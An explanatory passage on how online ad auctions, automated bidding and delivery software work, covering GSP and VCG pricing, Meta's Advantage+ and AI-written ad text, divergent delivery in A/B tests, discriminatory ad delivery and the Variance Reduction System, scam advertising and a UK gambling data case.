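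Pricing several positions is harder. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks a day and the lower one 80, whoever occupies them. A click is worth $10 to a hotel, $6 to a hostel and $2 to a campsite, and each bids that amount. Under the generalised second-price rule, each winner pays the bid of the advertiser just below it. The hotel takes the top position at $6 a click and makes a profit of $400 a day. If it bid $5 instead, it would drop to the lower position but pay only $2 a click and make $640, so it does better by bidding less than a click is worth to it.

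The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because of its presence. Without the hotel, the hostel would move up and gain 20 clicks worth $120, and the campsite would get 80 clicks worth $160. The hotel therefore pays $280, or $2.80 a click, and makes a profit of $720. In the lower position it would make $640, so it does best by bidding what a click is worth to it. If everyone bid honestly, the platform would collect $760 a day under the generalised second-price rule and $440 under VCG. The real gap is smaller, because advertisers lower their bids when doing so raises their profit.

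Google used the generalised second-price rule for search ads, and Facebook built its auction on VCG. With only one position for sale, as in the contest between the sofa and the tent, both rules give the ordinary second price. Some markets use neither rule. Google's exchange for ads on other publishers' websites, for example, has run first-price auctions since 2019. The winner pays its own bid, so bidders have to guess how far below their true value they can bid and still win.

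Published auction rules are sometimes incomplete. Instagram reserves the right to make adjustments that affect who wins and at what price. Google may run limited experiments in AdSense, its service for website owners, that discount some bids or change their priority.

Errors in prediction also affect the price. Suppose the tent ad's true purchase rate is 0.15%, half of what the model predicted. An impression is then worth only $0.015 to the tent shop, and the sofa ad should have won. Who loses money depends on how the shop is billed. Meta lets advertisers bid for an action but pay by the impression, as in the app maker example in Meta's *Bidding overview*. The tent shop would then pay $0.020 per impression, or $13.33 per purchase, which is more than its bid. If the shop paid only for purchases, Meta would bear the loss, collecting $0.010 per impression instead of the expected $0.020.

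### Automatic bidding and budget pacing

A small shop has no practical way to choose a bid for each of thousands of auctions a day. It can give Meta a goal and a budget and let the software bid. Meta's *Bid Strategy* describes four arrangements:

- **Lowest cost.** Meta seeks the cheapest results it can find and raises the bid as needed, with no limit on the cost of each result.
- **Cost cap.** Meta tries to get as many results as possible at or below an average cost the shop chooses, but does not guarantee it.
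- **Bid cap.** Meta bids as it likes up to a fixed maximum.
- **Minimum return.** The shop sets the sales it wants for each dollar of advertising. If it asks for $2, Meta should spend no more than about $50 to sell a $100 tent.

With a cost cap of $10, the shop might pay $6 for one purchase and $14 for another. A bid cap of $10 would rule out the $14 bid, but the shop could miss sales it would have wanted.

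The software also has to make the budget last. Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling* describes a standard setting in which an ad enters every relevant auction, and the software lowers its bid during the day if money is going out too quickly and raises it if too slowly. Suppose the tent shop has $100 a day and would pay up to $10 per purchase. Bidding the full $10 from midnight might buy 12 purchases at about $8 each and use up the money by breakfast. Lower bids spread over the whole day might buy 20 at $5 each. An advertiser can switch this pacing off when speed matters more than cost, such as during a flash sale or an election debate.

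Because of pacing, the ad someone sees can depend on how much of an advertiser's budget is left. If the software has cut the tent shop's bid to $6 when the woman opens Instagram, the tent ad scores $0.018 and loses to the sofa ad. An hour later the tent ad might win, although nothing about her or either product has changed.

Automatic bidding also weakens the case for second-price rules, which protect bidders who know what a purchase is worth and bid for themselves. Here Meta predicts the response, chooses the bid, runs the auction and collects the payment. The shop can see what it paid per purchase and leave if the figure is too high, but it is much less able to find out whether a lower bid would have won the same purchases. Meta has some reason to bid well, because satisfied advertisers spend more, but the auction's rules do not require it to.

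### How much the user's interest counts

The advertiser sets the bid in the formula, and the action rate is a forecast of whether the woman looking at her phone will do what the advertiser wants. Of the three quantities, only the quality term represents her interest separately from the advertiser's.

Instagram argues that the action rate serves her too, because people tend to respond to ads that are relevant to them. This is often true, since someone who wants a tent is better off seeing an ad for a tent than one for a sofa. But the forecast counts a purchase she will regret as much as one she'll be glad of. The ranking also multiplies the forecast by the advertiser's bid, so doubling the bid doubles the weight of her predicted response, although the ad is no better for her.

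The quality term measures her interest indirectly. Instagram's score uses feedback from people who view or hide the ad, along with signs of poor quality such as sensational language. The older Facebook guide also lists people's experience after clicking and how often they have already seen the ad. If she hides a tent ad because it annoys her, its score falls, but the score may miss a leak she discovers a month after buying the tent, because she may never go back to the ad to complain.

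The platform also decides how many dollars a bad experience is worth. In the auction above, a penalty over $0.010 gives the slot to the sofa ad and a smaller one leaves the tent ad in place, even though the woman's dislike of the tent ad is the same in both cases.

A penalty can raise the platform's income. With a penalty of $0.006, the tent ad still wins, but it now needs a score of $0.026 before the deduction, so the shop pays $8.67 per purchase instead of $6.67. Meta's expected income from the impression rises from $0.020 to $0.026. With a penalty of $0.012, the sofa ad wins and the income falls to $0.018. Meta would earn most in this auction from a penalty just under $0.010, because the shop would pay more for the disliked ad but still win. A platform that looked further ahead might accept the lower income, because people who see too many bad ads may leave and generate no future impressions,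 but it would still consider her interest only as far as it affected its own.

Feizi and colleagues note that search ad auctions typically aim to maximise the total benefit to the platform and the advertisers, without counting the benefit to the user. For ads written into a chatbot's answers, they suggest also predicting how satisfied the user will be, because a badly placed ad could spoil the answer. The designer would still have to decide how much weight to give that prediction.

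### Likely buyers who need no ad

When an advertiser wants people to install an app, Meta says it shows the ads to those "more likely to install". Predicting who will act is different from predicting whose behaviour the ad will change. The estimated action rate is the probability that a person buys if she sees the ad. The ad's incremental effect on her is that probability minus the probability that she would buy without seeing it.

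Suppose Ana has a tent in her online basket and is waiting for payday. Seeing an ad for the tent would raise her chance of buying it from 4.9% to 5%. Ben has only begun to think about camping, and the ad would raise his chance from 0.4% to 1%. At a bid of $10, an impression for Ana scores $0.50 and one for Ben scores $0.10, so the ad is far more likely to win the auction for Ana. If 1,000 people like Ana saw the ad, 50 purchases would be recorded, but the ad would have caused only one of them. Among 1,000 people like Ben, it would have caused six of the 10 recorded purchases.

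More data of the same kind would not correct this. A record of people who saw the ad shows how many of them bought, but not how many would have bought anyway. A larger model trained on those records could predict Ana's purchase more accurately and so lead the shop to spend even more on advertising to her. Estimating the ad's effect requires comparing people who saw it with similar people who did not, such as those from whom Wernerfelt and colleagues withheld ads at random.

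The two quantities are often correlated, so a high action rate is still useful, and in that experiment targeting likely buyers worked better than targeting likely clickers. An auction could instead multiply the bid by the estimated incremental effect, which would favour Ben. But the platform would have to keep withholding ads it could have sold, and the effect is much harder to estimate than the purchase rate. For people like Ana, the platform would have to distinguish 50 purchases in 1,000 from 49.

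## Learning from responses and testing messages

A woman scrolls past an ad for a tent. Meta records that she did not buy, and its software slightly lowers its estimate of how likely similar people are to buy from similar ads. When someone like her next opens Instagram, Meta uses the new prediction in the ad auction, and a different ad may win. Meta then records that person's response and updates its predictions again.

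The loop produces its own training data, because its predictions affect which ads people see. If the predicted response rate for an ad is too low, the ad wins few auctions and gets few responses that could correct the error. Purchases can also come days after someone sees an ad. If someone sees the tent ad on Monday and buys on Friday, their data looks the same until Friday as that of someone who will never buy.

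### Exploring and exploiting

To find out whether a rarely shown ad works, the system has to show it to some people instead of the ad with the best results so far. Researchers call this "exploration" and use "exploitation" for showing the ad that has done best.

Suppose the tent shop has two ads and 1,000 impressions. Ad A would get clicks from 2% of the people who see it and ad B from 4%, but nobody knows this yet. The system shows both ads equally often for a while, then gives all the remaining impressions to the one with more clicks, or picks at random if they are tied.

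| Test impressions for each ad | Chance of picking the worse ad | Expected clicks from all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 32 |
| 100 | 21% | 35 |
| 250 | 9% | 34 |
| 500 | No impressions left | 30 |

If the shop tests each ad on ten impressions, its choice is not much better than a coin toss. Testing each on 500 gives it excellent evidence but uses up all the impressions. Even the best of these plans gets fewer than the 40 clicks the shop would have got if it had known to use ad B from the start.

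A system can do better by shifting impressions gradually toward the ad that seems to work best. In Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, the system shows each ad with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one. If ad A has two clicks from 100 impressions and ad B has four from 100, B has about a 77% chance of being better, so it gets about 77% of the next impressions. The shares change as responses come in, and A can still recover from an unlucky start.

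Splitting 1,000 impressions among 150 versions of an ad, instead of two, would give each version fewer than seven. The system therefore has to apply what it has learned from other ads and advertisers. Meta now also uses language models to "reason about ad content" when matching ads to people, according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI*. That may help with new ads that have no record of responses.

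New campaigns still go through a learning period, when results are less stable. Meta's documentation sets the threshold at 50 of the desired actions within seven days, according to Jon Loomer's *Is the Learning Phase 10 or 50 Events?*. Loomer, who writes about Meta ads, briefly saw a version that required only ten in three days. Google's *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it* gives a maximum of around 50 conversions or three conversion cycles. A conversion cycle is the time from a click to a conversion.

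An advertiser needs about 16,700 impressions to get 50 purchases at a purchase rate of 0.3%, but only about 1,700 to get 50 clicks at a click rate of 3%. A small shop therefore has a reason to pursue clicks even though it wants sales. Changing the campaign can also restart the learning period. Meta's *Distribute and grow* recommends making several changes at once so that the campaign only has to relearn once, but warns that the advertiser may not be able to tell which change made the difference.

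### Handing over the choices

Advertisers used to choose the audience, the wording and the placement (where the ad appears) themselves, and the feedback loop worked within those choices. Since 2022, Meta has been taking over more of these choices through a set of tools called Advantage+. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some material for the ads, and Meta's software then chooses who sees which version, where and at what price.

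If an advertiser describes an audience, Meta treats most of the description as a suggestion. In practice, only location and minimum age remain firm limits. Ads can appear on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, Threads and other companies' apps. If the advertiser excludes even one of these placements, the whole campaign loses Advantage+ status.

Google's equivalent, Performance Max, opened to all advertisers in 2021. A single campaign can run on Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other companies' websites. The advertiser provides a goal, a budget, text and pictures. The advertiser can also suggest an audience, but Google's software may look for buyers outside it.

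Meta's evidence for automation is encouraging but limited. When it launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns, it reported a 12% lower cost per purchase in 15 tests against advertisers' usual campaigns. These A/B tests compared two versions of a campaign without a group that saw neither, so they cannot show how many purchases would have happened anyway. According to PPC Land, Meta's finance chief later cited Underneat, an Indian clothing brand that gained 13% more purchases after switching from manual set-up. Meta described that gain as incremental, but it is one success that the company chose to publicise.

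Automation also removed a control that could have helped advertisers avoid spending money on people who were likely to buy without seeing an ad. Older shopping campaigns let an advertiser cap the share of the budget spent on existing customers, but Rijo reports that the new structure has no equivalent.

### Ads written to win clicks

Meta has offered advertisers AI-written versions of their text since November 2023. The first model imitated examples of good ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained on people's clicks.

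Advertisers had often tried several texts with the same picture and audience settings. The researchers paired these texts, marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred, and trained a "reward model" to score new texts accordingly. They then used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to adjust AdLlama so that it wrote texts with a high value of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β KL − α length(*y*)

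Here *x* is the advertiser's text, *y* is AdLlama's version and *r* is the reward model's score. KL measures how far AdLlama has moved from its starting model, and β and α set the size of the two penalties. The researchers added the length penalty because AdLlama tended to write text that was too long.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with about 3.1%. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. The experiment did not compare AdLlama with human writers working alone, and the advertisers chose which suggestions to use.

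Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to show clearly how well a single ad text works. AdLlama can therefore learn to attract more clicks without increasing sales. A newer ad-writing system, *RELATE* (2026), includes conversions in its reward, along with requirements for relevance, factual accuracy and variety.

AdLlama learned from a fixed set of past results. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of its own ads back into training, so that it could try kinds of text no advertiser had written and keep those that worked. This feedback loop would then shape the message as well as determine who sees it.

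### How far Meta has automated advertising

In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to let companies create and target ads entirely with AI by the end of 2026. A business would only need to supply a picture of its product and a budget.

By early December 2026, Meta had built most of the parts of an end-to-end AI advertising system, but advertisers were not yet routinely using them all together. According to *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026), the suite Meta announced in June needs only "context and guidance" from advertisers. A month later, Meta (2026) told investors that 9 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI tools for making ads, and that it was still rolling out tools to turn performance data into creative decisions. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported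 that in October Meta was still testing some features for analysing ads and advising advertisers.

By the second quarter of 2026, Advantage+ was bringing in revenue at a rate of $75 billion a year, about 31% of Meta's revenue at that quarter's pace. These figures overstate how much of the plan is complete, because a campaign can qualify for Advantage+ through its budget, audience and placement settings even if people made the ads.

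Agencies complained that Meta's Advantage+ was adding AI images, translations and links they had not approved, and one agency, Exverus, withdrew live ads (Rijo, 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*). Under terms in force since 30 October, the advertiser alone is responsible for such changes.

### When each ad gets a different audience

An advertiser who wants to know which of two messages works better can run an A/B test. The platform randomly divides the audience, making half eligible for ad A and half for ad B. But within each half, its delivery software selects the people most likely to respond to that ad. The two ads can therefore reach different kinds of people, which researchers call divergent delivery, and the test then mixes the effect of the message with the effect of the audience.

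Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, found that ads in the same test reached audiences with different shares of women. They were helping the City of Detroit recruit staff in 2018, and tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived near the city, without targeting either sex. The ads made 533,161 impressions on 96,150 people, of whom 50.2% were women. The audience was 52.2% female for ads for domestic violence officers, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% female for ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. The gap was wider between two unrelated public service ads. The audience was 57.0% female for one showing children in a classroom and 50.8% female for one showing children and male coaches on a sports field.

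Most of these gaps are small, and a researcher could correct for a difference in sex alone. But Facebook's software used far more information than its reports included, so the audiences may have differed in other ways that nobody outside the company could check.

Divergent delivery can even make the better ad lose a test. Braun and Schwartz imagine an audience of "Poets" and "Quants", with one ad built around words and another around numbers. The table gives their example in extra customers per 1,000 people reached.

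| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Extra customers among Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Extra customers among Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Quants' share of the people reached | 42% | 74% |
| Extra customers overall | 20 | 24 |

The words ad works better on both groups, but the numbers ad wins the test because the platform showed it mainly to Quants, who respond more to either ad. If Quants had made up 57% of both audiences, the words ad would have won by 23 to 20. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The advertiser sees only the bottom row, so it cannot detect the reversal.

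The problem is common. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms, comparing audiences on 86 measures that included age, sex and activity. In 22% of these comparisons, the averages differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, the study's threshold for a meaningful difference. The share was only 0.16% in 3,204 "lift" tests, which compare people eligible to see a campaign with a random group from whom Meta withholds it.

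Many of the A/B tests deliberately used different audiences or budgets. Among tests with matching settings, the share with meaningful differences was still 14.4% when the objective was conversions, but 5.1% when it was awareness, which depends less on the software finding particular people. Only three of the 181,890 tests met stricter conditions, such as a single fixed picture and about one impression per person, and none of the three showed meaningful differences. Seventeen older tests that met the same conditions showed few differences.

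Four of the five researchers worked for Meta, at least part-time. They argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful, because it shows how each ad would perform in a normal campaign. This defence is fair for a shop that only wants to choose an ad for Facebook, although the test still does not measure incremental sales. It does not help someone who wants to use the winning message on a poster, where no software will find the right audience for it. Academic researchers often have the same difficulty, and *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) warns that marketing studies keep misdescribing what these tests measure. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of social media comments, reduced the problem by buying enough advertising to reach nearly everyone in a chosen area, which left the software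 little choice of audience.

AdLlama's training data may have the same flaw. If Meta's software showed two versions of a text to different kinds of people, the version with more clicks may have reached people who click more. The reward model would then have learned to score that version higher because of who saw it.

### What the loop can discover

The sorting that spoils a test of messages can help an advertiser sell. Braun and Schwartz give the example of a landscaper with one ad about beautiful gardens and another about saving water. The software might show the first mainly to people who post about crafts and the second mainly to people who comment on photos of nature. It can do this without the landscaper or anyone at the platform suggesting it, as long as the two groups respond differently and something in their data distinguishes them.

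The software also doesn't need a name for either group. Burtch and colleagues describe how Meta summarises each user as 72 numbers for ranking ads. These numbers are based on details such as which pages the user has liked and how many ads they have clicked.

AI-written variants give the loop more appeals to test. The instructions for creating the imitation model's training examples included "empathize", "pose as a question" and "focus selling point". If a shop runs several versions, the loop might mostly show the sympathetic one to a worried customer and the shortest to an impatient customer, without anyone having labelled either customer as worried or impatient. It could match people to a misleading promise in the same way, which is one way ad delivery can become harmful.

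Delivery patterns alone do not prove that the software has found a real preference. In Detroit, women may have seen more of some ads because of what other advertisers were bidding for their attention, or because the software predicted responses from the pictures before it had much response data. Even when the preference is real, the advertiser may learn little about it, because the platform reports results by broad categories such as age and sex. The landscaper might see that the water-saving ad did well without finding out that it appealed to people who comment on photos of nature.

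## Who ends up seeing which ads: discrimination, scams and vulnerable buyers

Little harm is done when delivery software shows a water-saving ad mainly to people who like nature photos, but the same sorting matters more when the ad offers a job or a home. US law forbids discrimination in advertising for housing, employment and credit. Yet an employer could ask Facebook to show a vacancy to adults of both sexes and still reach an audience that was 90% male.

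### Neutral instructions, skewed audiences

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Discrimination through optimization* by spending more than $8,500 on ads of their own. In their main tests, they ran ads with different content but the same target audience, budget and timing. If other advertisers' bids made men cheaper to reach that day, this would affect all the ads equally, so any difference in who saw them had to come from how Facebook's software treated the content.

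Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records, which are public and include race. They uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then use Facebook's report on where people saw the ad to estimate how many of them were Black.

The audience for a bodybuilding ad was more than 75% male, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was more than 90% female. Few people would object to that, but the researchers also advertised eleven kinds of job. The audience for lumber job ads was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for janitor job ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female. The Black share of the audience for housing ads ranged from 51% to 72%, depending on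 the ad. The researchers ran all these ads themselves, so we can't infer from them how large the skew is for job and housing ads in general.

The skew appeared as soon as the ads started running, before many people could have responded. Ali and colleagues suspected that Facebook's software was analysing the pictures, so they made some 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the file still contained the image. When the ads were open to all adults in the United States, the audience was about 60% male for hidden "masculine" pictures and about 45% male for hidden "feminine" ones. Viewers could not tell the white squares apart, so Facebook must have been classifying the images automatically.

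Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found a different cause. They ran an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach men and women equally, but fewer women than men saw it. Advertisers compete to reach younger women, which raises the price of showing them ads. Suppose it costs $5 to show an ad to 1,000 men and $8 to show it to 1,000 women. Software set to get the most clicks from a fixed budget will favour men unless women are at least 60% more likely to click, even if it doesn't predict that women are less interested in science.

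Ali and colleagues tested this explanation by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. Both causes are therefore real, but they call for different remedies. An advertiser who is losing auctions for women can spend more, but a larger budget helps less if the software predicts that women won't click on an ad for lumber jobs.

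These studies don't suggest that anyone at Facebook intended to keep women out of lumber jobs, but the company had been warned about the problem. In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged it with housing discrimination, partly over ad delivery. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" about delivery, and Ali and colleagues published evidence of skewed delivery the next month. A March 2019 settlement with civil rights groups restricted how advertisers could target housing, job and credit ads, but left ad delivery largely unchanged. Facebook did not introduce a system to correct the skew until January 2023, almost four years after the evidence became public.

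### The Variance Reduction System

The change came from a lawsuit that the Justice Department called its first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to build a system that would make the audience for each housing ad more closely match the people eligible to see it. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed. In the third quarter of 2026, the company's revenue was $64.6 billion, or about $115,054 every 14 seconds.

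Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) works:

1. The advertiser declares that an ad is about housing, employment or credit. Meta also looks for undeclared ads on these subjects and refuses to run them.
2. Meta sets a baseline from the people who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad on its platforms in the past 30 days. Someone who saw 200 ads counts twice as much as someone who saw 100.
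3. As the ad runs, Meta measures each group's share of the impressions. It takes people's sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surname and ZIP code.
4. Meta calculates the gap between the baseline and the actual audience, which it calls the variance.
5. A model then raises or lowers the ad's bid for each potential viewer to reduce the variance. The model receives a numerical summary of the viewer, but not a label for the person's race or sex.

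The formula for the variance is

variance = ½ Σ |*e* − *d*|

where *e* is a group's share of the baseline, *d* is its share of the ad's impressions, and the sum covers all the groups. If the baseline is half men and half women, but 60% of the impressions go to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. One impression in ten would have to move from women to men to match the baseline.

VRS offsets the predicted response by adjusting the bid, without changing the prediction itself. If the software predicts that a woman is half as likely as a man to click on an ad, doubling the bid for her gives the ad the same score for both, apart from the quality term.

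The final targets for Meta allowed some variance. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% had to have a variance of 10% or less by sex, and 81.0% had to have a variance of 10% or less by estimated race. The audience in the example above, with 60% women, would just meet the 10% limit.

An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checked Meta's results every four months. It used totals that Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own. Lacking more detailed data, it created an artificial dataset to supplement its analysis. Guidehouse could check Meta's calculations but had little means of checking the figures behind them.

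### What outside tests found

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched VRS on. The ads were for things like golf, hair products and colleges, because Meta might have rejected undeclared ads for real housing. They measured race in half of the pairs and sex in the other half.

Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With VRS, it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of the 18 pairs, so there was less to correct. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average audience of the VRS ads, which is a weakness because those ads were bound to look fairly close to their own average. The test is good evidence that VRS makes the audiences of different ads more alike,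 but weaker evidence that those audiences match the people eligible to see the ads.

With the VRS correction, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.0% more. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, the audience shrank in both groups being compared. This kind of fairness can leave everyone with fewer opportunities, which researchers call "levelling down".

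The settlement allowed this because its targets were based on impressions instead of people. As Imana and colleagues point out, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also gave a small ad the same weight as a huge one. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% received 78.9% of the impressions. Meta could therefore have met the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers found no evidence that it did, but the reviewer was not required to check.

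Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads but published no targets for them. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without VRS, 55–60% Black when the ad was declared as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% Black when it was declared as a housing ad. This was only one ad, which the researchers ran on three audiences, but the results suggest that the voluntary version was much weaker than the one a court could enforce.

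VRS did not cover education. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) compared Meta ads for three for-profit colleges with ads for three public ones that were similarly easy to get into. The for-profit ads reached relatively more Black users, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the three pairs. The skew increased when the researchers used pictures and text like those in the colleges' own ads. Seeing these ads too often may harm people, because graduates of some for-profit colleges do badly in the job market. American for-profit colleges already had a larger share of Black students than public ones, 25% compared with 14%, and some critics accuse them of targeting racial minorities. An ad system trained on past behaviour can continue such a pattern even if the advertiser no longer targets by race.

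### Splitting the budget and missing data

An advertiser could instead run a separate campaign for each group. Imana and colleagues compared a single $20 campaign under VRS with four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The four campaigns usually reached more people in every group. But US housing, job and credit advertisers aren't allowed to target people by sex or race, so Meta would have to split the budget for them.

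*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes a state agency that used Google ads to promote a website for small business owners and wanted to reach men and women equally. When the agency told Google to maximise clicks, men received 55.0% of the impressions for which Google had guessed the person's sex. When it asked for conversions, which here meant a second click on a useful link, there was no consistent skew. Men were more likely to click on the ad, while women were slightly more likely to convert. The choice of proxy, clicks or conversions, may therefore have affected who heard about the service.

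Google labels some people's sex as "unknown", and a campaign aimed only at men and women leaves them out. This group may include more poor people, who often leave fewer traces online, and more people who are neither male nor female. The agency tested campaigns with and without the "unknown" group and split the budget equally between the sexes.

| Campaign seeking clicks | Men's share of impressions |
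|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% |
| Split, leaving out people of unknown sex | 52.2% |
| Split, including them | 54.7% |

Splitting the budget equally between men and women did not produce equal audiences, partly because impressions for women cost more. Including people of unknown sex left the original skew almost unchanged, and the small improvement could easily be due to chance. Splitting the budget also raised the cost per impression, especially when people of unknown sex were excluded.

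Errors in guessing people's race can also hide real skew in ad delivery, as *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) showed using simulated ads. Suppose one ad's audience is 70% Black and another's is 50%, but the method mislabels a fifth of the people in each racial group. The first audience will appear to be 62% Black and the second 50%, so the measured gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. VRS also relies on estimated race, and it is unclear whether Meta corrects for such errors.

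### Whether the settlement still binds Meta

The settlement has almost certainly expired, which would have ended the court's power to enforce it. It took effect on 27 June 2022. In January 2023 the Justice Department gave 27 June 2026 as the last day of court oversight, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, gives the same date. Meta and the government could have asked the court to change the agreement, but neither source mentions an extension.

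Meta may still be using VRS by choice. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, found only trivial edits to Meta's help page on special ad categories between 28 June and 1 August. Advertisers probably still have to declare these ads, then, but this does not show whether Meta still adjusts their delivery, or how strictly.

The Fair Housing Act still applies. Under the settlement, the government gave up its claims over conduct up to June 2022 and promised not to sue over the same allegations during the settlement's term. That promise has lapsed, so the government could sue over later conduct. But a new federal case looks unlikely, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on "disparate impact", the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its results, whatever the intention. Delivery skew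 is a clear example of unequal results without proven intent.

### Scam ads

An ad system that can find likely buyers for a tent can also find likely victims for a fraud. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about scam advertising. In late 2024, Meta had projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, such as illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. In one document, Meta estimated that people saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, on its platforms each day, or about four or five for each daily user. In another, it estimated that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

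Meta's software often flagged these advertisers as suspicious, but Reuters reported that Meta banned an advertiser only if the software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If those estimates are accurate, there are nearly 19 scammers for every honest business among advertisers just below that threshold. Leaving them all in place makes sense only if wrongly banning an honest business is about 19 times as bad as letting a scammer continue, which is hard to defend when people can lose their savings to the scams.

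Instead, Meta charged suspected scammers more for their ads to discourage them. Like the quality penalty in the tent auction, such a surcharge can increase the platform's income from any ad that still wins. Meta said that in its tests the policy reduced scam reports and slightly lowered its ad revenue.

According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. If a retired man clicks on an ad in which a faked celebrity recommends an investment, the software treats the click as a sign of interest and shows him more ads like it. Like the buyer of the leaky tent, he may discover the problem too late to report the ad.

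Meta's staff knew roughly how much money scam ads brought in, and knew that personalisation sent more of them to people who clicked, though Reuters did not report that Meta had designed its system to find victims. The documents also suggest how much revenue Meta was prepared to lose by acting against suspicious advertisers. In the first half of 2025, the team vetting them was not supposed to take action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure, and expected penalties of up to $1 billion.

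Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's work. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but did not provide a corrected figure. He also said the 0.15% was not a hard limit, that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, but reports miss victims who never complain.

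Two US senators called for federal investigations after the report, and in December 2025 the US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam ads. Later that month, Reuters reported that Meta had considered verifying the identity of all its advertisers, at a cost of about $2 billion, but had decided to do so only where governments required it. By then, EU negotiators had agreed on rules under which a platform that knew about a scam and failed to remove it would have to reimburse banks for some fraud losses. This would give platforms a financial reason to set a lower threshold.

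Other advertising systems also carry deceptive ads. For *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) collected ads from 450 news websites around the world. About a third of the sites carried ads leading to deceptive promotions disguised as articles, often with hard-to-see disclaimers or fake testimonials. Of these promotions, 44% concerned sensitive subjects such as health products.

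### A problem gambler's data

A legal product can also do serious harm when its most responsive customers are addicted to it. In January 2025 the High Court in London ruled on such a case, RTM v Bonne Terre. RTM, whose name the court withheld, was a recovering gambling addict. He sued two companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming, a large British online bookmaker, over their use of his data in the late 2010s.

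The bookmaker held records of his deposits, bets and losses, and collected more data through cookies. It used this information to profile him and choose which marketing to send him. Over about two years, it sent him more than a thousand marketing emails.

The bookmaker argued that he had agreed to the cookies and the marketing. Data protection law requires consent to be freely given, and Mrs Justice Collins Rice found that his gambling had become so compulsive that his consent fell short of this standard. She found that the profiling was also unlawful, because its purpose was to support the marketing. She stressed that her decision depended on his circumstances and did not mean that gambling companies generally lacked their customers' consent. The company said it disagreed with the judgment and would consider an appeal.

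The bookmaker intended its marketing to encourage betting, but the court did not find that it had set out to exploit addicts. In 2024, a separate investigation by Britain's data protection regulator found no evidence that Sky Betting and Gaming had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers, but the regulator reprimanded the company for sharing visitors' data with advertising firms before visitors could refuse cookies.

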